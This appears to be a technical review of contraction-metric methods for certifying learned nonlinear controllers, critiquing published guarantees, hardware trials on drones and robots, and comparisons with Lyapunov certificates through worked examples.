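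Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, apply conformal prediction to the model error and keep the contraction metric, which they compute for a known approximate model by sum-of-squares programming. A network predicts the difference between the real system and the model, and the controller cancels as much of this difference as the inputs can reach. They record the largest remaining error over each calibration run. The conformal bound s on this score replaces the disturbance size ε in the tube formula. With probability at least 1 − α, a new run that starts close enough to its reference stays within √(b/a)·s/λ of it throughout.

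The guarantee combines a proof for the metric with statistics for the error. It assumes nothing about the form of the error, but computing the scores requires knowing the error along each calibration run. Simulation gives this error exactly, while on a real machine engineers have to estimate it by differentiating noisy measurements.

Wei and colleagues tested a simulated three-variable system that responded to its inputs more weakly than the model predicted. They trained the network on 1,260 trajectories and calibrated on 540, and 96.7 per cent of 245 test runs stayed inside the 95 per cent tube. A planar drone stayed inside its tube in all ten test flights, but that is weak evidence, because a tube that held only 75 per cent of flights would contain all ten about one time in 18.

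The paper also points out a circularity. Once a planner uses the tube to avoid obstacles, it chooses different references from those in the calibration runs, and the ranking argument no longer applies. The paper proposes calibrating twice, with one set of runs to size the planner's tube and another to recompute the limit. For this to work, the second set has to follow references planned with the first tube. If the recomputed limit is larger, the tube was too narrow, and widening it changes the references again.

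### Measuring the error in flight

Chou and colleagues' planner has to stay near its data, so it offers little while the model is still poor. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Guaranteed Nonlinear Tracking in the Presence of DNN-Learned Dynamics With Contraction Metrics*, want good tracking from the first flight, before any learning. They assume that the unknown term d(x) acts through the same channels as the inputs:

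dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)(u + d(x)).

An error of this kind is called *matched*. If a metric satisfies the CCM condition and the full Killing condition for the known part of the system, it also satisfies them for the true system, whatever d is. Matched errors therefore don't require a tight bound on the slope of the model error, the requirement that made Preciado's transfer theorem hard to apply.

The controller then needs only the current value of d, not the whole function. A predictor runs the known equations alongside the machine. After each interval of T seconds, the gap between the predicted and measured states, divided by roughly T, gives the average effect of d over that interval. The controller chooses the smallest correction that shrinks the distance to the reference at the required rate for every value of d within a margin of the estimate. If the margin is valid and the motors stay within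 their limits, the machine converges exponentially to the reference even without the learned model, which only helps the planner find more efficient routes.

The margin comes from a formula that uses an assumed limit on the size of the disturbance d, its Lipschitz constant and the greatest speed at which the state can change. In the test, a simulated planar drone, d never exceeds 3.54 newtons. A margin of 0.1 newtons would require an update interval of at most 2.04 × 10⁻⁷ seconds, or about five million updates per second. Zhao, Guo and colleagues used 0.002 seconds because that was short enough for a margin of 0.1 in simulation, so the theorem, though correct, does not cover the controller they simulated. At 0.002 seconds, the formula gives a margin of about 980 newtons, nearly 300 times the largest possible disturbance. They acknowledge that the formula usually overestimates the error at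 least tenfold, and sometimes by a factor of 10,000.

Faster updates are not a practical way to close the gap, because the estimator also divides sensor errors by the update interval T. A velocity error of 0.01 metres per second appears as an unexplained acceleration of 5 metres per second squared when T is 0.002 seconds, and of about 49,000 metres per second squared at the interval the formula requires.

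In the simulations, the drone flew three routes around obstacles with no learned model, a moderate one and a good one. Without disturbance estimation, the contraction controller let the drone stray far from its route and sometimes hit an obstacle, except with the good model. With disturbance estimation, the drone converged to its planned path in every case. The moderate model was learned from nine exploratory flights. The good model was learned from data taken directly from the true disturbance function, so the experiment does not show that exploration would have collected enough data. The good model reduced a combined measure of control effort and flight time on all three routes, while the poorer models increased it on some.

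A sideways wind on a planar drone is not matched, because the propellers cannot push sideways without first tilting the drone. The method does not cover unmatched errors, which the paper leaves to future work.

### Models that contract by design

Another strategy is to restrict the learned model so that it is always contracting, or always stabilizable. For example, the model could be dx/dt = −2x + h(x), where h is a network with Lipschitz constant at most 1. Training can enforce that limit by scaling the weight matrices, since the product of their largest singular values bounds the constant when the activation functions have slopes of at most 1. The model contracts at rate 1 in Euclidean distance for any weights that respect the limit.

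More flexible designs add a change of coordinates. If z = φ(x) is a smooth, invertible map with Jacobian J, and the dynamics of z contract in ordinary distance, then the dynamics of x contract under the metric JᵀJ, as in the two-state example earlier. Preciado describes work by Jaffe et al. that builds contraction into the model through a special network form and learned coordinate changes. In neural contractive dynamical systems, a network outputs an always negative definite Jacobian, and the program integrates it along a path to recover the dynamics. However, a matrix of network outputs is not generally the Jacobian of any function, so the recovered dynamics may have a different Jacobian from the one the network outputs.

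When a system has control inputs, the learned model should be one that some controller can make contracting. According to Boffi and colleagues, Singh and co-authors trained a model and a control contraction metric together and found that the contraction requirement can reduce the data needed to learn to control the system.

A learned model can be contracting even when the machine it was fitted to is not. Suppose the machine is the earlier system dx/dt = x − x³, which settles at either 1 or −1, and all the recordings come from near x = 1. The contracting model dx/dt = −2(x − 1) fits them well and predicts that every state moves to 1, but a machine that starts at −0.5 goes to −1. More recordings near x = 1 would not expose the mistake. With recordings from both sides, no contracting model would fit, because a contracting model cannot have two resting points. To conclude that the machine is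 contracting, we also need bounds on the model error and its slope, as in Preciado's theorem, and fitting the model does not provide them.

The objection is weaker when the learned motion is a plan rather than a model of the machine. Boffi and colleagues mention two studies that learn contracting motions from human demonstrations. If someone bumps the robot arm, it can restart the motion from its new position, and the planned path still converges to the demonstrated one. The remaining risk is that the arm's controller fails to follow the plan.

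### Certifying every model that fits the data

Some recent methods design a controller directly from the measurements, without fitting a model first. They assume the dynamics have the form dx/dt = Fζ(x) + Bu, where ζ(x) is a list of known functions and F and B are unknown matrices. If the columns of X₁, Z₀ and U₀ hold the measured derivatives, the values of ζ and the inputs, then X₁ = FZ₀ + BU₀. For any matrix G with Z₀G = I, the feedback u = U₀Gζ(x) gives the closed loop dx/dt = X₁Gζ(x), which does not contain F or B. *Event-triggered control of nonlinear systems from data* (2025) uses this form to search for a G that makes the loop contract in a constant metric over a chosen region. The closed-loop formula is exact only if the measurements have no noise.

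Noisy data can be consistent with many models. *Sum-of-Squares Data-driven Robustly Stabilizing and Contracting Controller Synthesis for Polynomial Nonlinear Systems* (2025) assumes that the noise lies in a known set, which limits the possible models, and accounts for the remaining uncertainty when designing the controller. For example, let dx/dt = θx + u with θ unknown, and let each measured derivative be wrong by at most 0.1. With u = 0, suppose the measured derivative is 0.5 at x = 1 and 1.1 at x = 2. The first measurement puts θ between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second raises the lower end to 0.5. The feedback u = −1.6x therefore contracts at rate 1 or faster for every θ that fits the data.

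This is a proof, not a statistical statement, but it assumes the list of functions is complete. The system dx/dt = 0.5x + 0.05x² + u fits both measurements equally well, but under the same feedback it stops contracting once x exceeds 11.

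## Tests in reinforcement learning and on physical machines

A designer who trains a controller by trial and error, or runs it on a real machine, gets the machine's true response without writing down its equations. The contraction condition can still help by shaping what the controller learns or correcting its output. Studies of this kind since 2019 mostly report better tracking, but the guarantees they call "certified" rest on very different grounds.

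### Early trials

*Learning Stabilizable Nonlinear Dynamics with Contraction-Based Regularization* (2019) used a metric to improve a learned model of a four-rotor drone. The researchers flew the drone in a vertical plane and fitted the model to samples from about two minutes of flight. They also required the model to satisfy the condition for a control contraction metric at 3,100 states. These extra states need no measurements, because the condition involves only the model and the metric.

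With 150 training samples, the constrained model predicted new data slightly worse than an ordinary fit, but the drone flew much better with it. Each model was used to plan a figure of eight and to design a linear-quadratic regulator to follow it. With the ordinary model, the drone became unstable as it sped up, and a pilot took over just as it hit the ground. With the constrained model, the errors stayed bounded, though the drone grazed the ground at one point. The drone's controller did not use the metric, so the flights support using the condition to choose a model but do not test a certificate.

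*Neural-Rendezvous* (Tsukamoto, Chung and colleagues, 2022) presents a controller for a spacecraft meeting an interstellar object, a body from outside the solar system whose orbit is known only roughly. A neural network imitates an optimiser that needs about 2,000 seconds per decision. The controller then adds the smallest correction that brings the spacecraft towards its planned path at a required rate. The distance to the path comes from a hand-derived function for mechanical systems, similar to the one for robot arms, so there was no metric to train.

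The resulting error bound allows the initial estimation error to reach k times its expected size, and the probability that the bound holds contains the factor 1 − 1/k. Even if the other assumptions never fail, a probability of 90 per cent therefore requires allowing for an initial error ten times the expected size. The bound also assumes that the navigation system's errors stay below a known function of time.

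The team ran the hardware test on platforms that float on air bearings over a very flat floor and steer with eight thrusters. They scaled 25 encounters down from about a million kilometres to a few metres, and all 25 satisfied the bound. If the encounters were a random sample, this result would rule out a success rate below 89 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but the team chose ones that fitted in the room. The thrusters also moved the platforms according to the spacecraft's equations of motion, so the test covered the hardware and the computing but not the orbital model. In another test, up to 20 drones weighing 27 grams each swapped positions without colliding. For one such manoeuvre, the network's solution used 36 per cent more control effort than an optimiser's solution, which took 75 minutes to compute.

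### The metric as a reward

C3M trains a controller to satisfy the contraction condition at each sampled state, without considering the error over a whole run. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, from the University of Illinois, introduces a method called CARL that does consider it. CARL fits a network to samples of the machine's dynamics, then trains a metric on this model with C3M's loss. At each step, the controller earns the reward

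1/(1 + (x − x\*)ᵀM(x)(x − x\*)),

which is 1 on the reference and falls towards 0 far from it. The controller learns from this reward by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the controller. The metric stays fixed for several of these updates before it changes again.

The stability theorem concerns the controller that earns the highest total reward, and it assumes that some contracting controller exists. A controller whose error stays constant loses the same reward c at every step. Its total loss is c/(1 − γ), where γ < 1 is the *discount factor*, which makes each later step count less. A contracting controller loses less because its error shrinks, so the best controller cannot settle at a constant error. The paper proves that the best controller's error tends to zero for any γ between 0 and 1.

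This gives no convergence rate, and so no tube. For exponential convergence, the theorem requires γ < e^(2μT) − 1, where T is the time step and μ is the rate at which the lost reward shrinks under the contracting controller. The experiments used γ = 0.99. At 10 steps per second, this would require μ to exceed 3.4 per second, but the training target for the contraction rate was 0.5. PPO is also not guaranteed to find the best controller.

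A further theorem uses conformal prediction to bound the average error when the model is wrong, but the bound is vacuous. The theorem takes the square root of the sum of squared errors over κ steps and divides by κ, where an average would divide by √κ. A constant error of 10 metres then gives 10/√κ, which tends to zero as κ grows. Any controller with bounded error therefore satisfies the inequality, however large the error.

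The case for CARL therefore rests on its experiments. The table gives the average tracking error in simulation (lower is better), with each run's error divided by its initial value and summed over the run. The broad model was learned from 100,000 samples spread over the state space, and the narrow one from 10,000 samples near reference paths. PPO uses the same reward with M = I and needs no model.

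| System | CARL, broad | CARL, narrow | C3M, broad | C3M, narrow | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.07 | 1.47 | 1.06 | 10.8 | 1.56 |
| Planar drone | 7.49 | 7.87 | 29.6 | 33.2 | 12.7 |
| Drone near the ground | 2.47 | 2.53 | 2.63 | 3.88 | 2.64 |
| Ten-variable drone | 5.55 | 5.75 | 6.97 | 5.96 | 5.84 |

CARL clearly beat PPO on the planar drone and, with the broad model, on the car. On the other two systems, the differences were smaller than the uncertainty. The comparison with C3M favors CARL, because CARL's controller trained in a simulator that ran the true equations, while C3M used only the fitted model.

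In the hardware tests, every method used the same fitted equations. The team tested a small wheeled robot (TurtleBot3), a drone with flapping wings, and a six-legged robot with 18 joints. They recorded 26 runs per robot, using 20 to fit the model, 5 to choose the controller, and one as the test path, which they ran from five starting states. CARL tracked best on all three. C3M lost the path completely on the wheeled robot, and several of its runs diverged on the six-legged one. Every method tracked poorly on the flapping drone, and C3M and PPO steered it out of the safety zone early. PPO could probably have done better if the team had varied the simulator's parameters during training, a common way of preparing controllers for real machines.

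C3M's failures may also be due more to the models than to the hardware. The wheeled robot's model has speed and turning rate as inputs, like the simple car model for which no metric can satisfy C3M's condition on unreachable displacements. The six-legged robot's model has the same problem because it also stands still at zero input. CARL trains its metric on the same conditions, so on these two robots it tracked well with a metric that could not have been a valid control contraction metric.

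### The metric as a penalty in training

Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026), in *ContractionPPO*, trained a four-legged robot to hold a handstand on a moving platform. The controller reads the robot's own sensors and sets targets for the joints. During training, a separate network sees the full simulated state, including the robot's position and velocity, and outputs a metric M. With e = x − x\* and V = eᵀMe, the training loss adds a penalty wherever

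dV/dt + αV ≤ −εV

fails, where α corresponds to 2λ and ε is a safety margin. The metric stays behind in the simulator, and only the controller runs on the robot.

The certification claim assumes that if the condition holds with a margin at the sampled states, it also holds at the states between them. As in the grid check for trained metrics, showing this requires a bound on how fast the condition can vary and a known spacing between samples. The paper assumes that finite bounds exist on the slopes of both networks, the size of the dynamics and several other quantities, but it reports no values for them or for α and ε. It also assumes that the region explored in training is forward-invariant.

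The theorem that uses these values has a sign error, so having them would not have helped. It adds up bounds on the sizes of the terms in the contraction condition and concludes that the system contracts if the sum is less than α. But α is on the same side of the condition as those terms, so it should be added to the sum. For dx/dt = x with M = 1, the condition requires 2 + α ≤ 0, which is false for every positive α. The theorem requires 2 < α, so with α = 3 it would certify a system whose trajectories diverge. With the sign corrected, the requirement can never hold, because α is positive and a norm is never negative, so it cannot distinguish decay from growth. A usable version would need something like the logarithmic norm, which can be negative.

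Another problem is that the controller's inputs, as the paper describes them, do not include the robot's position. Two robots that stand half a metre apart on a uniform surface with the same joint angles receive the same commands, so they stay half a metre apart. No metric on the full state can therefore satisfy the contraction condition at a positive rate.

The handstand results are still strong. The robot had to stay within 0.8 metres of its starting point. In the paper's table, ContractionPPO never failed in 2,500 episodes, while PPO failed in 99 per cent, RMA (a method that adapts to changing conditions using the robot's own sensor history) in 20 per cent, and TumblerNet, another learned controller, in all of them. ContractionPPO also failed every time when M was fixed at the identity. The paper's text gives different failure rates of 10 per cent for ContractionPPO, 89 for PPO and 38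 for RMA. ContractionPPO failed much less often than the other methods in both sets of figures.

In a wind tunnel, the real robot held its handstand inside the circle at wind speeds of 4.8 to 9.6 metres per second, though it had never trained in strong wind. The wind tests had no baseline, so they do not show how much the metric contributed. Zinage and colleagues also used the method to balance a humanoid robot on the moving platform.

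### The metric as a filter on the input

In *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator*, Maitan, Toschi and colleagues (2026) let a controller learn on the real machine. A hydraulic cylinder pushes against a stiff spring, and the controller must make the force follow a reference. A conventional controller multiplies the force error by one gain and the error's running total by another, and the learned part adjusts both gains 100 times a second. The learned part uses soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses stored experience, and starts from a version trained in simulation.

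Exploration could make the machine unstable, so a filter checks each input before it reaches the valve. If the contraction condition fails, the filter applies the smallest correction Δu that restores it:

2vᵀMB·Δu ≤ −vᵀ(dM/dt + (A + BK)ᵀM + M(A + BK) + 2λM)v.

The model has eight state variables, but the force error is the only nonzero component of the displacement v, so the filter tests just one diagonal entry of an 8 × 8 matrix. Passing this test does not guarantee that errors shrink in other directions. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (2, −1) has negative diagonal entries but an eigenvalue of +1. Errors in the chamber pressures, for instance, can grow and then affect the force.

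The metric also differs in kind from those in C3M. The training program simulated runs under stable and unstable controllers on a learned model of the machine, and rewarded metrics for which the condition held on the stable runs and failed on the unstable ones. The resulting metric detects instability, which makes it sensible to use in a filter, but this training does not prove convergence.

In a test with randomly chosen gains, many with the wrong sign, the machine became unstable without the filter and stayed stable with it. The filter's corrections averaged only 0.3 per cent of the largest allowed input. The paper's table lists the condition as "verified" at 74.75 per cent of time steps before filtering and 37.5 per cent after. These figures appear to count violations, since the figure for a controller known to be stable is 0.14 per cent. If so, the condition still failed at more than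 a third of the steps with the filter on.

The filter could not prevent instability when the gain on the force error exceeded 100. Maitan and colleagues suspect that the cause was sensor noise, or that the filter, at 100 updates a second, was too slow for the machine. They therefore limited the learned controller to gains between 15 and 90 on the error and between 5 and 15 on its running total. The upper ends of these ranges are the gains of the fixed controller they already knew to be stable. Limiting the gains may be much of the reason training stayed safe, although the team reports less oscillation with the filter than without it.

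After training, the team measured the force error on sine waves with an amplitude of 300 newtons. Training on the machine gave a modest gain at 2 cycles per second, with a typical error of 11.3 newtons against 13.0 for both the simulation-trained controller and the fixed one. At half a cycle per second, the fixed controller was better, with 3.3 newtons against 5.5.

The paper's title describes the method as safe, but reducing the force error does not cap the force. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) notes more generally that contraction usually concerns stability rather than explicit limits on the state.

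### What trials on hardware can establish

Tests on hardware revealed effects that a proof about the original equations would have missed. The wheeled robot moved at 82 per cent of the commanded speed and turned at 68 per cent of the commanded rate. Thrust readings from the flapping drone arrived so late that the Illinois team calculated the thrust from past commands instead. The drone's soft wings also made direct control unreliable, so the team converted each command into a target position for its built-in controller. As a result, the control loop used in flight differed from the one for which they had trained the metric.

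A trial can also disprove a certificate. If two runs on the machine drift further apart than the certified bound allows, some assumption behind the bound is false, whether about the model, the disturbance or the region. Successful runs provide much less evidence about the states they did not visit. At 95 per cent confidence, five successes from five starting states rule out only success rates below 55 per cent, and only for starts drawn in the same way along the same path.

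No one had verified a learned metric over a whole region for any of these machines. The spacecraft platforms come closest, because their distance function is derived algebraically from the equations of motion, but their error bound still depends on assumptions about navigation. Many methods have not been tested on hardware. *Enhanced Robust Tracking Control* (2025), which learns disturbances during operation to improve a contraction-based controller, leaves real-world use to future work.

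The ten-variable drone in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* is the natural candidate for combining a verified metric with a physical test, since it already has the metric and has flown in simulation. Its guarantee covers only very small disturbances, so a real flight would expose the controller to conditions outside the theorem unless the designers first find a metric with a much smaller gain.

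## Contraction certificates compared with Lyapunov certificates

A contraction metric proves that every pair of trajectories in a region converges, which is more than many tasks require. A hovering drone only needs to return to one state, and a Lyapunov function proves this with less computation and often with a tighter error bound. An engineer who has one kind of certificate can sometimes derive the other.

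### A Lyapunov function for displacements

A contraction metric M(x) gives a Lyapunov function for a larger system whose state is x together with a small displacement δ from it. This system obeys dx/dt = f(x) and dδ/dt = A(x)δ, and V(x, δ) = δᵀM(x)δ falls along each of its trajectories.

In *A differential Lyapunov framework for contraction analysis*, Forni and Sepulchre build a general theorem on this fact. They allow any V comparable to a power of some length of δ, so V may also be the largest absolute entry of δ, which leads to the logarithmic-norm test. Suppose dV/dt ≤ −α(V) throughout a connected forward-invariant region. If α(V) = 2λV, all trajectories in the region converge to each other exponentially. If α is only zero at zero and increasing, they still converge, perhaps more slowly. If α = 0, the distance between them never exceeds a fixed multiple of its starting value.

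Tools from Lyapunov theory then carry over. According to LaSalle's principle, a Lyapunov function whose rate of change is zero at some states can still prove convergence if no trajectory can remain in those states. Forni and Sepulchre prove a version for displacements and apply it to a boost converter, a circuit that raises a direct voltage. Let δ₁ be a displacement in the inductor's current and δ₂ one in the capacitor's voltage. The displacement energy ½(Lδ₁² + Cδ₂²) falls at the rate δ₂²/R, because only the resistor R dissipates energy. This rate is zero when δ₂ = 0, so the energy satisfies the contraction condition only with λ = 0. But a nonzero δ₁ immediately starts to change δ₂, so δ₂ cannot stay at zero for any nonzero displacement, and all trajectories converge.

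A contraction metric also gives a Lyapunov function of the state alone. When f does not depend on time, the velocity f(x(t)) obeys the same linear equation as δ, so V(x) = f(x)ᵀM(x)f(x) decreases at a rate of at least 2λV. An engineer can write down V without knowing where the equilibrium is.

### One attracting trajectory or every pair

A Lyapunov function can also compare two full states. In *A Lyapunov approach to incremental stability properties*, Angeli (2002) characterised the stability of trajectories with respect to one another by a continuous function W(x₁, x₂) that measures how far apart two states are and decreases along every pair of trajectories. Angeli's result covers systems that do not depend explicitly on time, and Rüffer, van de Wouw and Mueller (2013) extended it to systems that do in *Convergent systems vs. incremental stability*.

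For a system with a contraction metric, the squared geodesic distance between two states is an incremental Lyapunov function W(x₁, x₂). *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (Tran, Rüffer and Kellett, 2016) shows that a discrete-time system is contracting if and only if it has a W that lies between two constant multiples of |x₁ − x₂|² and decreases at each step by at least a constant multiple of |x₁ − x₂|².

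Some systems have an incremental Lyapunov function W but no contraction metric. For dx/dt = −x³, W = (x₁ − x₂)² decreases along every pair of distinct trajectories. But the Jacobian is zero at x = 0, so an infinitesimal displacement there never shrinks, and no metric gives a positive contraction rate. W can also be hard to find. Forni and Sepulchre report that in applications a distance can be considerably harder to construct than the local measure of length that generates it.

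Rüffer and colleagues compare incremental stability with an older property, convergence. A system is *convergent* if it has exactly one solution that stays bounded for all past and future time, and every other solution converges to it. The two properties are similar, but neither implies the other. For example, the system dx/dt = t − x is incrementally stable but not convergent, because all its trajectories grow without bound.

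Their example of the opposite case is a system in the plane whose reference travels round a circle. A state at a distance r > 1 from the reference approaches it as dr/dt = −r while turning around it at r² radians per second. Half the squared distance to the reference is a Lyapunov function, so every trajectory converges to the reference. But if two trajectories start 100 and 100.05 units from the reference in the same direction, the outer one turns slightly faster, and after half a second they are on opposite sides of the reference, 121 units apart. Their separation has grown by a factor of about 2,400. This factor is larger for trajectories that start further out, so no single bound on it covers all pairs.

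Rüffer and colleagues prove that the two properties are equivalent on a closed and bounded forward-invariant set. A machine's working region is normally bounded, so in principle the properties are equivalent there. In practice, a bounded region that includes both of those starting points must still allow for the 2,400-fold growth.

When the target is an exponentially stable equilibrium, a contraction metric exists on every closed and bounded part of its *basin of attraction*, the set of states from which trajectories converge to it. *Computation and verification of contraction metrics for exponentially stable equilibria* (Giesl, Hafstein and Mehrabinezhad, 2019) restates this theorem and the earlier result that a contracting region contains exactly one equilibrium. The choice between the certificates therefore usually depends on how hard each is to find and check, and on how good its bounds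 are, rather than on whether it exists.

### One equation, several certificates

The earlier system dx/dt = x − x³ has stable equilibria at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0. No contraction metric covers an interval containing both stable points, because the interval would also contain 0. At 0 the velocity is zero, so dM/dt is zero and the contraction condition becomes 2M + 2λM ≤ 0, which no positive M satisfies.

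For the system ẋ = x − x³, the interval from 0.5 to 2 is forward-invariant and contains only the equilibrium at 1. The identity metric fails on this interval because the Jacobian A = 1 − 3x² is positive below x = 0.577. With M = x⁻², dM/dt + 2AM = −4x²M, so the contraction rate is 2x², which is at least 0.5. M falls from 4 at x = 0.5 to 1/4 at x = 2, so the overshoot factor is √16 = 4. With M = x⁻⁶, dM/dt + 2AM = −4M, so the rate is 2 everywhere. No metric can give a faster rate, because small displacements from the equilibrium shrink at rate 2. However, M now falls from 64 to 1/64, which raises the overshoot factor to 64.

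The Lyapunov function V = (x − 1)² satisfies dV/dt = −2x(x + 1)V. Since x(x + 1) is at least 0.75 on the interval, every trajectory approaches 1 at a rate of at least 0.75, with no overshoot.

Much of the overshoot under M = x⁻² is avoidable, because the metric has to vary only below x = 0.707, where the Jacobian is too weak to give the rate 0.5. Setting M = x⁻² below that point and M = 2 above it keeps the rate and lowers the overshoot factor to √2. The table compares the certificates on the interval. Its last column gives an upper bound on the steady error when the disturbance never exceeds 0.05. The bounds for the metrics come from the tube formula, and the bound for V comes from the same argument applied to |x − 1|.

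| Certificate | What it proves | Rate | Overshoot factor | Error limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 1 | nothing below x = 0.577 | – | – | – |
| M = x⁻² | every pair converges | 0.5 | 4 | 0.40 |
| M = x⁻², constant above 0.707 | every pair converges | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| M = x⁻⁶ | every pair converges | 2 | 64 | 1.6 |
| V = (x − 1)² | every trajectory converges to 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.067 |

The true steady error is at most 0.026, so every limit is loose, and the limit of 1.6 is wider than the interval. V gives the tightest limit because it proves a weaker property, which concerns only the distance to 1. A metric also has to account for growth in the gap between trajectories. Two trajectories that start close together near 0.5 both approach 1, but the gap between them first grows by 2.6 per cent.

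The difference widens as the region approaches the unstable point. On the interval from 0.01 to 2, V still proves convergence without overshoot, although the guaranteed rate falls to 0.01. A small displacement at 0.01 grows about 38-fold before it shrinks, so every metric on this interval has an overshoot factor of at least 38, and the factor for M = x⁻⁶ is 8 million.

M = x⁻⁶ is, up to a constant factor, the metric that measures distance in the coordinate z = 1/x², where the equation becomes dz/dt = −2(z − 1). In that coordinate, all pairs with x > 0 converge without overshoot. In the original coordinate, trajectories from 0.001 and 0.002 are 0.23 apart after 6.6 seconds, and pairs that start closer to zero can reach a separation of this size from an arbitrarily small initial gap. Rüffer and colleagues note that Angeli's definition of incremental stability depends on the coordinates for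 this reason. The contraction condition does not depend on them, provided that the metric changes along with the coordinates, but the overshoot factor and the error limit in metres do.

### Moving targets

A steady push of −0.05 moves the resting point of x − x³ from 1 to 0.974. V = (x − 1)² now rises between these two points, so it still limits the error to 0.067 but no longer proves that the state settles. The metric x⁻² still satisfies the contraction condition on the whole interval, at a rate of 0.4 instead of 0.5. This proves that the state settles at a single point, without requiring that point to be calculated. The same problem is more severe in Koelewijn and colleagues' example, where a Lyapunov function for the undisturbed loop did not reveal that a push would start an endless oscillation.

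A Lyapunov designer can answer with a *tracking Lyapunov function* V(x, x\*), which is zero when the state is on the reference and falls for every reference the machine may follow. Add an input to the example, dx/dt = x − x³ + u, and set u = u\* − 2(x − x\*). The error e = x − x\* then obeys

de/dt = −(1 + x² + xx\* + x\*²)e,

and the bracket is never less than 1. So V = e² proves convergence to every feasible reference at rate 1. This V is also a contraction metric, M = 1. In general, a tracking function (x − x\*)ᵀP(x − x\*) that falls at the same rate for every reference in a convex region is equivalent to a constant contraction metric M = P, and the two methods coincide.

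Contraction and Lyapunov certificates differ when no constant metric works. The Lyapunov function V(x, x\*) then has to be a more general function of both states, much like Angeli's W, and its inequality involves x, x\* and u\*. That makes 14 variables for a planar drone with six state variables and two inputs, and 28 for a drone with twelve state variables and four inputs. The contraction condition involves only x when the metric satisfies the Killing condition, the input matrix is constant and the controller has the form π(x) − π(x\*) + u\*. But for a controller like C3M's, whose gains depend on both x and x\*, the contraction condition also involves all 14 variables for the planar drone.

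Contraction also has an advantage in design. *Backstepping design for incremental stability* (2010) observes that most design methods guarantee stability but not incremental stability, and Zamani, van de Wouw and Majumdar (2012) still found very few that enforce the stronger property. Manchester and Slotine have since provided a systematic method based on a convex program, whereas the corresponding search for a control Lyapunov function is not convex.

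Designers who train a controller to imitate an expert have reason to want the stronger property of incremental stability, because a small imitation error puts the machine on a slightly different trajectory from the expert's. *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (2025) notes that trajectories can be extremely sensitive to perturbations even in a system with *input-to-state stability*, the standard property that limits how far bounded inputs can drive the state from a fixed point. It cites recent work in which incremental stability makes learning from demonstrations possible.

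### What a computer has to check

For a machine with twelve state variables, checking a Lyapunov function requires verifying one inequality that contains the function's 12 partial derivatives. The contraction condition contains the 78 distinct entries of the metric M, their 936 partial derivatives, and the Jacobians of the machine and the controller. It must also hold in every direction, so writing it as a single inequality over a state and a unit-length direction gives 23 variables instead of 12.

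The same gap appears when the engineer computes a certificate without neural networks. Giesl and colleagues point out that linear programming can find a piecewise linear Lyapunov function, while the matching search for a metric is a semidefinite program, which takes more computation. To avoid that search, they solve the equation

dM/dt + AᵀM + MA = −C

approximately for a fixed positive definite matrix C, by matching it at a finite set of points. They then interpolate the result linearly over a fine triangulation and prove it valid by checking finitely many inequalities. If the equilibrium is exponentially stable, the method is certain to succeed once the points and triangles are fine enough. Preciado's retraining loop, which diverged on a coarse grid, has no such assurance. However, the number of points and triangles needed rises steeply with the number of state variables.

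Contraction has one advantage for verification near the target. There, a Lyapunov function and its rate of change both approach zero, so even slightly loose bounds leave the inequality undecided. In their 2026 tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues handle a continuous-time system by excluding a small set around the target where V < c₁. The check then proves that trajectories enter this set, but not that they converge to the target. The matrix form of the contraction condition avoids this problem because it compares relative rates and can hold with a positive margin even at the equilibrium.

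The Lyapunov check has a larger advantage in proving that trajectories stay in the region. For a system that moves in steps, x(k+1) = g(x(k)), the verifier proves that at every state x in a box, either V(x) is at least a threshold ρ, or the next state g(x) stays in the box and V falls by at least a fraction κ. This proves convergence and forward invariance together. Li and colleagues warn against first proving the decrease over the whole box and then looking for an invariant set inside it. This simpler approach tends to reject valid certificates, because V may rise in corners of the box that no relevant trajectory visits.

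### How far verified neural Lyapunov control has come

Researchers began verifying neural Lyapunov functions before neural metrics. Chang, Roohi and Gao's *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019) belongs to a line of work that trains on counterexamples and checks the result with logic solvers. According to Li and colleagues, such solvers scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. The check that proves convergence and invariance together follows later work by Yang and colleagues (2024) on neural controllers that act on the full state or on sensor outputs. α,β-CROWN can run this check on a graphics processor.

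Training methods have improved as well. Counterexample-guided training often needs a carefully chosen starting point, and the networks it produces may be hard to verify even when they are correct. Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the loss, as Davydov does for metrics, and so favours networks that the verifier can check. Li and colleagues report that, in a test on a planar drone, a model produced by certified training took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

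The number of state variables alone does not show which kind of certificate is more advanced. The Lyapunov check for a planar drone covers six, while the largest contraction check described above, by Davydov, Harapanahalli and Coogan, covers ten. But the contraction proof covers only tiny disturbances and does not show that the drone stays in the verified region. The Lyapunov check includes an invariant region, though only for a fixed target. The contraction results that include an invariant region are for systems with two state variables, and they rely on a separately verified Lyapunov function to define the region.

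### Regions, several resting points and cycles

A contraction metric M can define a region that trajectories do not leave, using the function V = fᵀMf, where f is the dynamics. For f(x) = x − x³ and M(x) = x⁻², V = (x² − 1)². For positive x, V ≤ 0.5625 between x = 0.5 and about x = 1.32. The contraction condition holds throughout this interval, so V decreases along trajectories there and none can leave. For a large neural network, the verifier would have to bound the product of the dynamics and the metric, which is harder than bounding a Lyapunov function trained for the purpose.

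The same V also covers both stable points. It satisfies dV/dt = −4x²V for every x, so every trajectory that does not start at 0 converges to 1 or −1. A Lyapunov function can prove convergence to a set in this way, but a contraction metric cannot, because it would force all trajectories in the region to converge to the same point.

Some machines are meant to keep moving, and they may have no contraction metric even when their trajectories converge to the desired motion. For example, suppose a point circles the origin of a plane at one radian per second while its distance r from the origin follows dr/dt = r − r³. All trajectories that do not start at the origin converge to the circle r = 1, but two points on opposite sides of the circle stay opposite forever, so no contraction metric exists. Engineers who study walking robots or oscillating circuits routinely face this situation.

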